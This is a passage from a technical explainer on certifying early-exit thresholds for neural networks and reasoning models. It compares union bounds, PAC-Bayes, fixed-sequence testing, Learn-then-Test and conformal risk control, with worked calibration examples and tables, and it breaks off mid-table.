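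All of these bounds assume that the developer committed to the system before the auditor drew the examples. Suppose instead that the auditor tests 20 unrelated networks, each on its own sample, and that each 95% bound fails exactly 5% of the time. The chance that at least one bound is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The naive threshold rule has the same problem, but it is less severe because the candidates share one calibration set.

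The simplest remedy is a union bound. The probability that at least one of K bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so the operator computes each bound with δ/K instead of δ. All K then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the operator may choose any of the thresholds after seeing the data. Hoeffding's margin becomes

√( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

Because K appears inside a logarithm, the bound loosens slowly as the list of thresholds grows. Going from one threshold to 100 raises the exact binomial bound for 12 errors in 400 from 4.8% to 6.9%. The operator may also give more of δ to the thresholds that seem most promising, provided they fix the division before seeing the calibration data.

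A union bound treats neighbouring thresholds as if their failures never overlapped, although they usually make nearly the same errors. When each input's loss jumps only once, from 1 to 0 as λ rises, the operator can do without the list. The measured risk at λ is then the share of inputs whose jump lies above λ, and the whole risk curve is one minus an empirical distribution function. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that such a function stays close to the true one everywhere at once, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. The one-sided version states that, for δ up to one half,

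P( R(λ) ≤ R̂(λ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) for every λ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is exactly Hoeffding's margin for a single threshold, so choosing among infinitely many thresholds does not widen it. But the margin has the same width at every level of risk, so it must be wide enough for thresholds where errors are common and vary most. In the example the bound is again 9.1%, worse than the 6.9% from 100 exact binomial bounds.

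A real early-exit network may give a wrong answer, then a right one, then another wrong one as λ rises. For such losses, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory offers a general tool. Their growth function m(n) counts the largest number of different error patterns that the candidates can produce on n examples. With one jump per input it is n + 1, far fewer than the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. A network with L exits and a single threshold changes an input's exit at no more than L − 1 values of λ, so it produces at most (L − 1)n + 1 patterns. For n of at least 2/t², Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove that

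P( some candidate's measured and true risk differ by more than t ) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−nt²/8).

If the growth function is only polynomial in n, the exponential term eventually outweighs it and the margin shrinks to zero. This happens whenever the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples on which the candidates can produce every possible error pattern, and it is 1 for losses with one jump.

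However, the constants are large. With 400 examples, one jump per input and δ = 5%, the formula gives a margin of 47 percentage points. Reducing the margin to two points, which would certify a true risk of at most 5% when the measured risk is 3%, takes about 357,000 examples.

### Why trained weights are harder to certify

If the error is measured on the training examples, the candidates are all the networks that training could have produced. *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) estimates a VC dimension of about 200 million for an early-exit image network with about ten million weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten categories, the resulting bound on the error rate exceeds 100%.

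PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of candidates with a measure of how far training moved the weights. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a "prior" P, a probability distribution over possible weights. After training, they choose a second distribution Q, typically the trained weights plus random noise. The bound applies to a randomised classifier that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. In the version that Langford proves, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

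kl(R̂_Q, R_Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ) ) / n,

where R̂_Q and R_Q are the measured and true risks averaged over Q, for R_Q above R̂_Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. It is zero if training changed nothing and grows as the data pull the weights away from the prior.

A rough calculation shows why this seldom certifies an error rate of 5%. Suppose the randomised classifier has a 3% error rate on 50,000 training images. For the bound to reach 5% at δ = 5%, KL(Q‖P) can be at most about 230. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². In a network with 5.4 million weights, training must then move a typical weight by less than 1% of σ. The noise on each weight would be over a hundred times larger than the change from training, and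 the network would still have to classify 97% of the training images correctly. An analyst can get a tighter bound by using part of the data to choose the prior, but must then compute the bound without those examples.

Langford compared the exact binomial bound with a PAC-Bayes bound on eight classification problems with 145 to 1,428 examples. He trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and held out 30% of the data for the binomial bound. The PAC-Bayes bound was informative but looser than the binomial bound, even when it used all the data. This evidence is old and comes from simple models, though Guo and colleagues report conventional PAC-Bayes margins of 17 to 21 percentage points for image networks on CIFAR-10.

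Bounds on training data are useful because held-out tests use up examples. When data are scarce, removing some from training can make the classifier worse, and on some of Langford's smaller datasets another training-set bound gave a tighter guarantee than holding out 20% of the data. This matters less for an operator who tunes an exit threshold, because the network's weights are already fixed and the operator uses the calibration data to choose one number instead of millions. With 100 candidate thresholds and a measured risk of 3%, a union bound with the kl form of Hoeffding's inequality certifies a true risk of at most 5% from about 1,600 examples. If the true risk never rises with λ, procedures that test thresholds in order can avoid the extra examples that the union bound requires.

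### PAC results for adaptive computation

Guo and colleagues propose a PAC-Bayes bound specifically for early-exit networks. It uses the entropy of the exit depth,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_L ln p_L),

where p_l is the share of inputs that leave at exit l. The entropy is zero if every input uses the same exit and ln L if the inputs spread evenly over all L exits. For a network with a fixed stopping rule, the bound is

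R ≤ R̂ + √( (H + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound assumes independent examples and a stopping rule that does not depend on the correct label, such as a confidence threshold. In experiments with six architectures on seven datasets, the reported bounds on the gap between measured and true error were 1.5 to 3.9 times the observed gap. For one image network with six exits, the observed gap on CIFAR-10 was 2.1 percentage points. The new bound was 3.2 points, compared with 18.4 for a PAC-Bayes bound that ignores depth.

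The formula is hard to accept as a bound for trained networks because it contains no term for the trained weights. A network that always runs to the last exit has zero entropy, so with 40,000 training images and δ = 5%, its margin would be 1.1 points even if it had memorised every image. The paper's fixed-depth network had a gap of 3.8 points, the largest of the four exit policies in that comparison. If n is instead the number of held-out images, the network is frozen and Hoeffding's smaller margin applies without any entropy term.

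The paper only sketches its proof, and the sketch also appears to contain a sign error. One step contributes ln L − H and another contributes ln L. These add up to 2 ln L − H, but the sketch cancels the two logarithms and keeps +H. Guo and colleagues advise against replacing validation data with their bound in high-stakes applications, and they prefer validation when more than 1,000 examples are available.

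For reasoning models, *PAC Reasoning* avoids the difficulty by fixing both models, the uncertainty score and the list of thresholds before calibration. It assumes that prompts are drawn independently from the population the system will serve, and that the upper confidence bound is valid at each threshold separately. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a system that keeps learning while it runs. It also measures loss relative to the thinking model. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the original guarantee is an average over all prompts, so losses can be higher on particular kinds of prompt.

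*PAC Reasoning* also reduces the compute needed for calibration by running the thinking model on only some of the prompts. It draws prompts at random from the calibration pool, with replacement, and gives more weight to losses on prompts it was less likely to check. Repeated draws can estimate the average loss on the pool very precisely, but they add no new prompts from the population. An operator who makes 10,000 draws from a pool of 500 still has only 500 independent examples, and the margin has to reflect that number.

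## How is an exit threshold chosen so that it is safe with high probability?

With a union bound, an operator who compares 100 thresholds must correct for all 100 comparisons. Testing the thresholds in their natural order, from cautious to aggressive, avoids this correction. The operator starts with the most cautious threshold, lowers λ as long as the evidence shows that the system is safe, and stops at the first threshold that fails the test. Each threshold then needs only the bound that an auditor would use for a single fixed system.

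### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Bates and colleagues developed this approach for models that return sets of labels, which they called risk-controlling prediction sets. Jazbec and colleagues applied it to early-exit networks. The operator computes an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ) on the risk at every threshold λ. Each bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, but the bounds need not all hold at once.

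The rule then selects the lowest threshold that the operator can reach without the bound touching the target:

λ̂ = min{ λ : R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ }.

If even the most cautious threshold fails, the network runs every input to the end.

Bounds that each hold at a fixed threshold do not automatically hold at λ̂, because λ̂ is chosen from the data. Bates and colleagues solve this by assuming that the true risk is continuous and never rises with λ. Let λ* be the lowest threshold with a true risk of at most α. By continuity, the risk at λ* is exactly α, and every unsafe threshold is lower than λ*. An operator can therefore select an unsafe threshold only by moving below λ*, which requires R̂⁺(λ*) < α. The bound at λ* is then lower than the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ. Because λ* depends on the population and not on the calibration set, the guarantee needs only the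 bound at that one fixed threshold.

The table below shows an invented example with 400 calibration questions, a risk target of 5% and a failure probability of 5%. It uses lost-correct risk as the loss and exact binomial bounds.

| λ | Questions lost, of 400 | Upper confidence bound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 1.6% | below 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 2.6% | below 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 8 | 3.6% | 0.17% |
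| 0.80 | 11 | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.75 | 14 | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 12 | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.65 | 21 | 7.5% | 65% |

The operator moves down from 0.95, fails at 0.75 and deploys 0.80. The bound at 0.70 is also below 5%, but the rule never gets there. (The number of lost questions can fall as λ falls, because an earlier exit is sometimes right where a later one is wrong.)

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a problem of multiple hypothesis testing. The journal version appeared in 2025. Each threshold on a finite grid has a null hypothesis that it is unsafe,

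H_λ : R(λ) > α,

and the operator certifies the threshold by rejecting this hypothesis. The evidence is a p-value, a number computed from the calibration set that is at most u with probability at most u whenever the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is therefore unlikely for an unsafe threshold.

For a right-or-wrong loss, the p-value comes directly from the binomial distribution. If a threshold loses k of the n calibration examples, then

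p_λ = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of losses in n independent examples when each is lost with probability α. This is the chance of seeing so few losses if the true risk were exactly α. If the true risk is higher, so few losses are even less likely, which makes the p-value valid for every unsafe threshold. In the table, 11 lost questions at λ = 0.80 give a p-value of 1.9%.

The p-value and the exact upper confidence bound come from the same binomial probability, so the bound is below α exactly when the p-value is below δ. Bates and colleagues point out this correspondence. It also holds for graded losses, for which Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality. An operator could also use the betting method, because one divided by the largest fortune a gambler reaches when betting against a risk of α is a valid p-value.

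A procedure that tests many thresholds on one calibration set must control the family-wise error rate, the probability of certifying at least one unsafe threshold. If it keeps this rate at or below δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all certified thresholds are safe. The operator can then choose any of them, even by comparing how much compute they use on the same calibration set.

The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which uses the union bound again. When K thresholds are tested, it certifies those with a p-value of at most δ/K. With the seven thresholds in the table, the significance level falls from 5% to 0.7%, so 0.80 fails and the operator has to deploy 0.85. If the seven belonged to a grid of 100, the level would be 0.05%. A threshold could then lose at most six questions, and the operator would have to deploy 0.90 or another threshold that meets this limit.

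### Why fixed-sequence testing needs no correction

Fixed-sequence testing tests each threshold at the full level δ. The operator chooses the order before seeing the calibration data, certifies thresholds in that order as long as their p-values are at most δ, and stops at the first that fails. In the example, a threshold can lose up to 12 questions and still pass its test, no matter how many thresholds are in the grid.

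For the proof, let λ_bad be the first unsafe threshold in the order. If there is none, the procedure cannot make a false certification. Otherwise, because the procedure stops at the first failure, the operator can certify an unsafe threshold only by also certifying λ_bad. The population and the order fix λ_bad, so its p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ. The probability of certifying any unsafe threshold is therefore at most δ.

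The proof requires the procedure to stop at the first failure. If the operator continued after the failure at 0.75 and accepted 0.70, the procedure would have a second chance to make a false certification, which the argument about λ_bad would not cover. The proof also requires the operator to fix the thresholds and their order before looking at the calibration losses, because otherwise λ_bad would depend on the data.

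Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that divides δ equally among several starting points. This helps when the safe region might lie in the middle of the grid. In the example, an operator could start at both 0.95 and 0.70 and test each sequence at 2.5%. The first sequence would still reach 0.80, but 0.70 would now fail, because its p-value is 3.6%.

The advantage of fixed-sequence testing over Bonferroni depends on the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues report large improvements in their experiments, but the difference was small in one test on labelling objects in photographs. They used 4,000 calibration images and 1,001 thresholds, and allowed up to half of the returned labels to be false on average. The median prediction contained six labels with fixed-sequence testing and five with Bonferroni (more is better). They also tried a bound that holds at all thresholds at once,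 in the tradition of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and found it very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 examples.

### The same search under two names

On a grid of thresholds fixed in advance, the rule for risk-controlling prediction sets is the same as fixed-sequence testing. Both start at the most cautious threshold, test each threshold in turn at level δ, and stop at the first failure. The only difference is the tail bound used in each paper, and the operator can swap one bound for another.

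Risk-controlling prediction sets do not need monotone risk on a grid, because the proof of fixed-sequence testing never uses monotonicity. They do not need it on a continuous range either, provided the true risk is continuous. The argument then uses the highest λ at which the risk crosses α, because an operator who selects an unsafe threshold must have passed that point. Bates and colleagues, however, write that monotonicity makes separate bounds sufficient, and that without it they would need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues also list monotone risk as a restriction of the earlier method and present its removal as an advance.

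A later paper states the weaker requirement directly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares upper confidence bounds with the target in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It notes that the guarantee does not require a monotone risk, which matters only for interpretation and for the power of the test. (The paper calls its procedure conformal risk control, although the guarantee holds with high probability.)

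Monotonicity still affects how much computation the operator saves. Suppose the risk is 7% at λ = 0.95, because late layers make some correct answers wrong, and 2% at λ = 0.80. With a target of 5%, the search will usually stop at 0.95 and never test 0.80, even though 0.80 meets the target. The guarantee is valid for any testing order fixed in advance, but a poor order certifies few thresholds.

Jazbec and colleagues recommend the upper-bound rule over Learn-then-Test unless the risk is known not to be monotone, and report that it saves more computation. Since both methods use the same search, the extra savings must come from other choices. They pair the upper-bound rule with the betting bound and a loss that gives credit when an early answer beats the final one, while their Learn-then-Test baseline uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and gives no such credit. An operator could use the betting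 bound and the same loss with Learn-then-Test.

Their printed formula also differs from the original by requiring the bound to be below the target only for λ′ > λ, whereas Bates and colleagues require it for λ′ ≥ λ. On a grid, the strict version selects the first threshold that fails. In the table it returns 0.75, whose upper bound is 5.4%. If the true risk jumped from 1% at one grid point to 20% at the next, the formula would select the unsafe point for almost every calibration set. An implementation on a grid should therefore check the bound at the chosen threshold too.

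### Choosing among several stopping rules

An operator may also have to choose between kinds of stopping rule, such as a confidence threshold and a fixed token budget. The settings within each kind can be ordered from cautious to aggressive, but there is often no natural order across kinds.

Dong and colleagues handle this by dividing δ equally among families of candidates. They use two families. One consists of token budgets, spaced 128 tokens apart up to 1,024 and 256 apart beyond that. The other consists of 101 thresholds for a small classifier that predicts whether stopping is safe. They set these thresholds using separate training questions, so the list and its order are fixed before calibration. With m families, they run fixed-sequence testing within each at level δ/m. Each family certifies an unsafe candidate with probability at most δ/m, so the probability that any family does is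 at most δ.

They then deploy the certified candidate with the lowest average compute on the calibration questions. The candidates always include full reasoning as a fallback.

Testing every family at the full δ would break the guarantee. Suppose that α and δ are both 5% and that there are 59 calibration questions. A candidate then passes only if it loses none of them, because a candidate with a true risk of 5% does so with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Suppose also that each of two families contains a safe, high-compute candidate followed by a low-compute one with a true risk just above 5%, and that the two low-compute candidates lose different questions. Each of these two passes with a probability of about 4.8%, and both pass with a probability of about 0.90⁵⁹, or 0.2%, so at least one passes with a probability of about 9.5%. The operator would then deploy an unsafe candidate, because it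 uses the least compute of those on the certified list. The failure probability is therefore almost twice the stated 5%.

At level δ/2, neither low-compute candidate could pass with 59 questions, because even a perfect score gives a p-value of 4.8%. Certifying any candidate now takes at least 72 questions, and with 72 the probability of certifying an unsafe candidate in this example is about 4.9%. If the two low-compute candidates always failed on the same questions, the operator could have used the full δ for both, but operators usually cannot know this in advance.

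Dividing δ can reduce the compute saved when calibration data are scarce. Dong and colleagues had only 99 graduate-level questions from GPQA-Diamond for calibrating Qwen3-32B. At the full δ of 5%, a candidate threshold could lose one question and still pass, but at 2.5% it could lose none. The combined procedure saved 7.6% of the tokens, compared with 19% for the learned rule alone, because the thresholds that the learned rule would have used had usually lost one question and so failed at 2.5%.

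Instead of splitting δ equally, the operator can give more of it to the family that seems more promising, as long as the shares are fixed beforehand. The operator can also test both families in a single sequence at the full δ, but then a failure in the first family prevents testing of the second. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a more flexible scheme from medical statistics, sequential graphical testing. When a candidate is certified, its share of δ passes to other candidates according to rules fixed in advance. For instance, if one family passed every test, its share could go to the other family, where testing would continue at the full δ.

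### Several risks or several thresholds

An operator may want to limit two risks at once, for example lost-correct risk to 5% and the share of badly formatted answers to 1%. A threshold is unsafe if it violates either limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each risk and use the larger one. The larger p-value is valid because an unsafe threshold can pass only if the p-value for a limit it violates is small. The operator does not have to divide δ between the risks, since a threshold must pass both tests.

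Choosing several thresholds is harder than controlling several risks, because combinations of thresholds have no natural order. A network with three early exits and 100 possible thresholds for each has a million combinations. With a Bonferroni correction, each is tested at a level of 0.000005%. With 400 calibration questions and a target of 5%, a combination can then lose at most one question and still pass, compared with 12 when thresholds are tested in a single sequence.

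The usual solution is to learn a testing order from separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues split the calibration set in two. On the first part, they compute the p-values of every combination and choose a path along which all the risks become harder to certify at about the same pace. They then run fixed-sequence testing along this path on the second part. A poorly chosen path doesn't affect validity, because they choose it without using the second part. They applied the method to an object detector with three thresholds, 6,250 combinations and three risks.

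Pareto Testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues proposed in 2022, also considers the amount of computation when choosing the path. The operator uses the first part of the data to find the Pareto frontier, the combinations that no other combination beats on one measure without being worse on another. The operator then orders these from the apparently safest to the riskiest and tests them in that order on the second part. The method suits transformers that can save computation in several ways at once, such as by exiting early, skipping attention heads and dropping input tokens.

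Splitting the data makes certification harder. With all 400 questions in one sequence, a candidate passes with up to 12 losses, or 3%. If the operator uses half of the questions to find the order, a candidate passes with at most four losses on the remaining 200, or 2%. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only when separate thresholds save enough computation to make up for the stricter test.

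## How much do the two guarantees differ on the same calibration data?

Suppose an operator has 500 calibration inputs and a risk target of 5%, and accepts a 5% failure probability for the high-probability guarantee. The loss is 0 or 1 and monotone, so each input has a loss of 1 below some threshold and 0 from that threshold up. The candidate thresholds are close enough that lowering the threshold λ adds inputs with a loss of 1 one at a time.

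Both procedures then lower λ until the next lost input would exceed a limit of k losses, and they differ only in k. Conformal risk control requires (k + 1)/501 to be at most 0.05, which allows k = 24. The exact binomial test allows 16. If the true risk were exactly 5%, a sample of 500 would contain 16 or fewer losses with probability 3.4%, and 17 or fewer with probability 5.6%, which is above the 5% allowed. The simple Hoeffding bound adds a margin of √(2.996/1000), or 5.5 percentage points, so it can't certify even a threshold that loses nothing. The kl form of the same inequality allows 14 losses, so the weakness lies in the simple bound and not in high-probability guarantees in general.

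### The distribution of the true risk

When at most k calibration losses are allowed, the true risk of the chosen threshold has a known distribution. Each input i has a drop point Tᵢ, the threshold at which its loss drops from 1 to 0. The true risk at λ is the share of the population whose drop point is above λ. The search ends at the (k + 1)-th largest of the n calibration drop points, because exactly k inputs still have a loss of 1 there.

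Now replace each drop point by the true risk at that threshold, Uᵢ = R(Tᵢ). This number is the rank of input i within the population, expressed as a fraction. If the drop points have a continuous distribution, Uᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest drop points have the smallest values of U, so the true risk of the chosen threshold is the (k + 1)-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. That quantity has a beta distribution:

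R(λ̂) ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k), with mean (k + 1)/(n + 1).

The true risk exceeds α exactly when at most k of the n uniform numbers are α or less, and so

P( R(λ̂) > α ) = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ).

The right-hand side is also the p-value of a threshold that loses k inputs. Vovk derived this result for conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and connected it to work on tolerance regions that goes back to Wilks in 1941. Statisticians had long distinguished tolerance regions that cover a given share of the population on average from those that cover it with a stated probability.

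| | Conformal risk control | Exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost inputs allowed, of 500 | 24 | 16 |
| Distribution of the true risk | Beta(25, 476) | Beta(17, 484) |
| Mean true risk | 4.99% | 3.39% |
| Standard deviation | 0.97 points | 0.81 points |
| Middle 90% of calibration draws | 3.5% to 6.7% | 2.2% to 4.8% |
| Chance of a true risk above 5% | 47.1% | 3.4% |
| Chance of a true risk above 6% | 15% | 0.3% |

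With conformal risk control, the true risk averages just under the target but exceeds it in nearly half of calibration draws. Most of these violations are small, and the chance of a true risk above 10% is less than one in 10,000. With the binomial test, the true risk averages about a third below the target and exceeds it in only about one draw in 30.

These figures don't depend on the model, the task or the quality of the confidence score. A better score lets the network stop earlier at the same risk, but it doesn't change how that risk is distributed. If many inputs share a drop point, as they may when the grid is coarse, the true risk tends to be lower. Vovk proves that in that case the binomial formula is an upper limit on the chance of exceeding the target. The inputs must be independent draws, as for the other high-probability bounds.

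Under conformal risk control, every search ends with 24 losses in 500, whether the true risk is 3.5% or 6.7%, so one cannot tell from the calibration data whether a draw was lucky.

### The same comparison on real data

Experiments with conformal prediction show a similar spread. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) report results for prediction intervals with a 90% coverage target and 100 calibration examples. Around 46% of the calibrated predictors cover less than 90% of new cases, close to the 45% the formula gives, and around 10% cover less than 86%.

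Vovk calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages at a 5% error level and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating this on eight random splits of one dataset. Error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, and six of the eight were above 5%. By the formula, 95% of such calibrations should have a true error rate below about 6.2%. Two of the measured rates were higher, but testing on 1,000 messages adds sampling error. The eight splits also overlapped, and Vovk notes that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors.

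Snell and Griffiths compared the two kinds of guarantee directly on the task of labeling objects in photographs. The loss was the share of missed labels, and they used 10,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each.

| Rule | Splits that exceeded the target | Average number of labels returned |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| High-probability rule with Hoeffding's bound | 0.0% | 3.57 |
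| Snell and Griffiths's rule at 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |

In this task, a more cautious rule returns more labels, much as a more cautious early-exit network uses more computation. The Hoeffding rule returned 22% more labels than conformal risk control. Snell and Griffiths's rule brought the violations down to about 5% with only 4% more labels, so most of the Hoeffding rule's extra labels came from its loose bound. An operator who rejects high-probability guarantees because they require too many extra labels or too much computation should first check which bound was used.

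Conformal risk control can exceed its target in well under half of trials. In a simulation by Snell and Griffiths with only ten calibration examples, a graded loss and a target of 40%, it did so in 21% of trials. Its average risk was 33.6%, so the rule was stricter than the target required with so few examples.

### How many inputs each guarantee needs

Each method has a smallest usable calibration set, the size at which it can first accept a threshold that loses no inputs. For α = 5% and δ = 5%:

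- Conformal risk control needs 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, which gives 19 inputs.
- The exact binomial test needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives 59.
- The simple Hoeffding bound needs √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ≤ α, which gives 600.

At a target of 1%, the corresponding sizes are 99, 299 and 14,979. The first two grow roughly in proportion to 1/α, but the size required by Hoeffding's bound grows with 1/α², so that bound is a poor choice for strict targets.

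Both guarantees give weak results with the smallest calibration set they allow. With 19 inputs, the conformal threshold has a true risk above 5% in 38% of calibration draws and above 14.6% in 5% of them. With 59 inputs, the binomial test has to stop before the first loss. Its threshold then has an average true risk of 1/60, or 1.7%, which is only a third of the 5% allowed, so the network runs deeper than it needs to.

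The gap narrows with more data. The next table shows how many losses each rule accepts, with the corresponding measured risk in brackets.

| n | Conformal risk control | Exact binomial | Simple Hoeffding | Conformal draws with true risk above 5% | Level that 95% of conformal draws stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 (4.0%) | 1 (1.0%) | none | 44% | 8.9% |
| 500 | 24 (4.8%) | 16 (3.2%) | none | 47% | 6.7% |
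| 2,000 | 99 (4.95%) | 83 (4.15%) | 45 (2.25%) | 49% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 499 (4.99%) | 463 (4.63%) | 377 (3.77%) | 49% | 5.4% |

The beta distribution explains the different rates. Conformal risk control requires only that the mean, (k + 1)/(n + 1), be at most α. The mean differs from the measured risk k/n by less than 1/n, so the correction is equivalent to about one extra loss at any sample size. The binomial test requires 95% of the distribution to lie below α, so the mean must be about 1.6 standard deviations below α. The standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/n), so the correction is about 0.36/√n at these settings. Hoeffding's correction is 1.22/√n, more than three times as large. Halving the gap between the measured risk and the target takes twice as many inputs for conformal risk control and four times as many for the other two.

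As the calibration set grows, the share of violations of the conformal target rises towards one half, because the mean risk moves up to the target and the distribution becomes more symmetric around it. The typical violation also gets smaller. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. With that many examples and a 5% target, there is a one-in-20 chance that the true risk is above roughly 6.2%. This would be acceptable for many products, but probably not where a contract or a regulator sets 5% as a hard limit.

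Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues observe that the two guarantees lead to the same predictor for large calibration sets. The thresholds converge slowly, however, and even with 10,000 inputs the binomial test accepts 36 fewer losses than conformal risk control.

### Converting one guarantee into the other

An operator who has one guarantee can derive a version of the other. Suppose a procedure keeps the true risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. In the remaining draws the risk can be at most B, the largest possible loss, so

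E[R(λ̂)] ≤ (1 − δ)α + δB ≤ α + δB.

In the example, the bound is just under 10%, but the actual mean under the beta distribution is 3.4%. The bound is loose because it also covers a system that fails on every input whenever the guarantee fails, which monotone right-or-wrong losses almost completely rule out.

Converting a PAC-style bound is a poor way to obtain an expectation guarantee. An operator who wants an average risk of at most 5% could certify a risk of 4% with a failure probability of 1%, because 0.99 × 4% + 1% is 4.96%. With 500 inputs, the exact binomial test then allows ten losses, whereas conformal risk control allows 24. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a refinement that integrates a concentration bound over all failure probabilities, but they describe the results as excessively loose in theory and in practice.

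In the opposite direction, Markov's inequality applies if the loss is never negative. If the average true risk is at most αδ, then

P( R(λ̂) ≥ α ) ≤ αδ/α = δ.

The operator therefore runs conformal risk control with a target of αδ, here 0.25%. This needs at least 399 inputs, and with 500 it allows no losses, compared with 16 for the binomial test. A threshold chosen this way has a true risk above 5% with a probability of about 7 in a trillion, far below the 5 in 100 the operator asked for. Markov's inequality is this loose because it uses only the mean and ignores how narrow the distribution is. Its one advantage is that it does not require independent inputs, provided "true risk" means the expected loss on the next input given the calibration set.

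With independent inputs and a right-or-wrong monotone loss, the beta distribution gives a much less conservative conversion. The operator runs conformal risk control at a stricter target α′, chosen so that the chance of the true risk exceeding α is at most δ. In the example, the binomial limit of 16 losses corresponds to α′ = 17/501, or about 3.4%, so conformal risk control with that target is the same procedure as the binomial test with a target of 5%.

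Several works recommend this adjustment for prediction sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates derive it in their textbook and show that the difference between α and α′ shrinks like 1/√n. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) calls it the Small-Sample Beta Correction, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues provide software for it. (Readers who implement the method from the latter paper should check the equation for the search. As printed, it sets the chance of falling short of the required coverage to the confidence level, such as 95%, instead of to the remaining 5%. A related formula in the appendix has it the right way round.)

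Vovk proves that a conformal predictor with error level α also satisfies a PAC-type guarantee at a somewhat higher level. For 500 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the beta distribution gives a level of 6.7% at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 10.5%. An operator who deploys the threshold with 24 losses can therefore report that the loss rate is at most 5% on average over calibrations and, with 95% confidence, at most 6.7% for this calibration.

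### Many calibrations or one

A guarantee on the average is most useful to someone who bears the total loss from many calibrations. Suppose a company sets a separate exit threshold for each of 200 customers, using 500 fresh inputs from each customer. With conformal risk control, the average true risk over the 200 thresholds is about 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points. If all customers send the same amount of traffic, the company's overall loss rate will almost certainly be very close to the target.

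About 94 of the 200 customers receive a threshold with a true risk above 5%, and about six of these have a risk above 7%. The lower risks of other customers don't help them. If the company used the binomial test instead, only about seven customers would have a risk above 5% and the average risk would fall to 3.4%, but the company would pay for more computation. Dividing δ by 200 would give the company 95% confidence that all 200 thresholds meet the target, but would allow at most nine losses in each calibration set.

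Frequent recalibration has a similar averaging effect over time, but only if it uses new inputs. With 500 new inputs every week and an unchanged population, the average true risk over a year has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points. If the operator instead reruns the procedure each week on largely the same calibration set, an unlucky draw persists from one week to the next.

The average is also the right quantity for someone who will send a single request and does not yet know which calibration set the operator will draw. That person's probability of a loss is at most 5%, counting the chance of both a bad threshold and a difficult input. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same point about coverage, where the guarantee applies to a predictor that has not yet been calibrated.

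An operator who ships one threshold and uses it for millions of requests relies on a single draw of calibration data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) remarks that a guarantee that holds on average may then be formally correct but offer limited reassurance. Snell and Griffiths quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut on the way to Mars who would rather know how likely his own spacecraft is to last than the average lifetime of an imaginary population of spacecraft.

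But Jaynes was arguing against confidence intervals, and his objection also applies to high-probability guarantees, because their 95% is a share of imaginary calibration draws too. The practical difference is that, in the 500-input example, 47% of those draws are bad under conformal risk control and 3.4% are bad under the binomial test.

The operator needs new data to learn more about the one threshold. *Conformal Tradeoffs* proposes fixing the rule on one part of the data and auditing it on an independent part, and *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) finds that a holdout test is generally the better way to get a tight probabilistic bound. But if the operator reserves 250 of the 500 inputs for the audit, a threshold passes at the 5% level only with six losses or fewer. A threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% passes about 3% of the time,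 and one with a true risk of 2.5% passes only 57% of the time. After a failure, the operator can't use the same 250 inputs to test a more cautious threshold at the full δ, so they have to calibrate to a much stricter target before the audit.

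## Do the guarantees survive when more computation sometimes worsens an answer?

An early-exit network sometimes has the right answer at one exit and a wrong one at a later exit, which researchers call overthinking. Raising the threshold λ to be more cautious can make such an input continue past the exit that had the right answer, which increases its loss. The proof of conformal risk control assumes a monotone loss, meaning that no input's loss ever increases with λ.

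Some losses violate the assumption more often than others. The table below covers four inputs to a network with three exits. Each entry lists the loss from stopping at exits 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and raising λ moves an input to later exits, further right in the list.

| Answers at exits 1, 2, 3 | Absolute error | Performance gap | Lost-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
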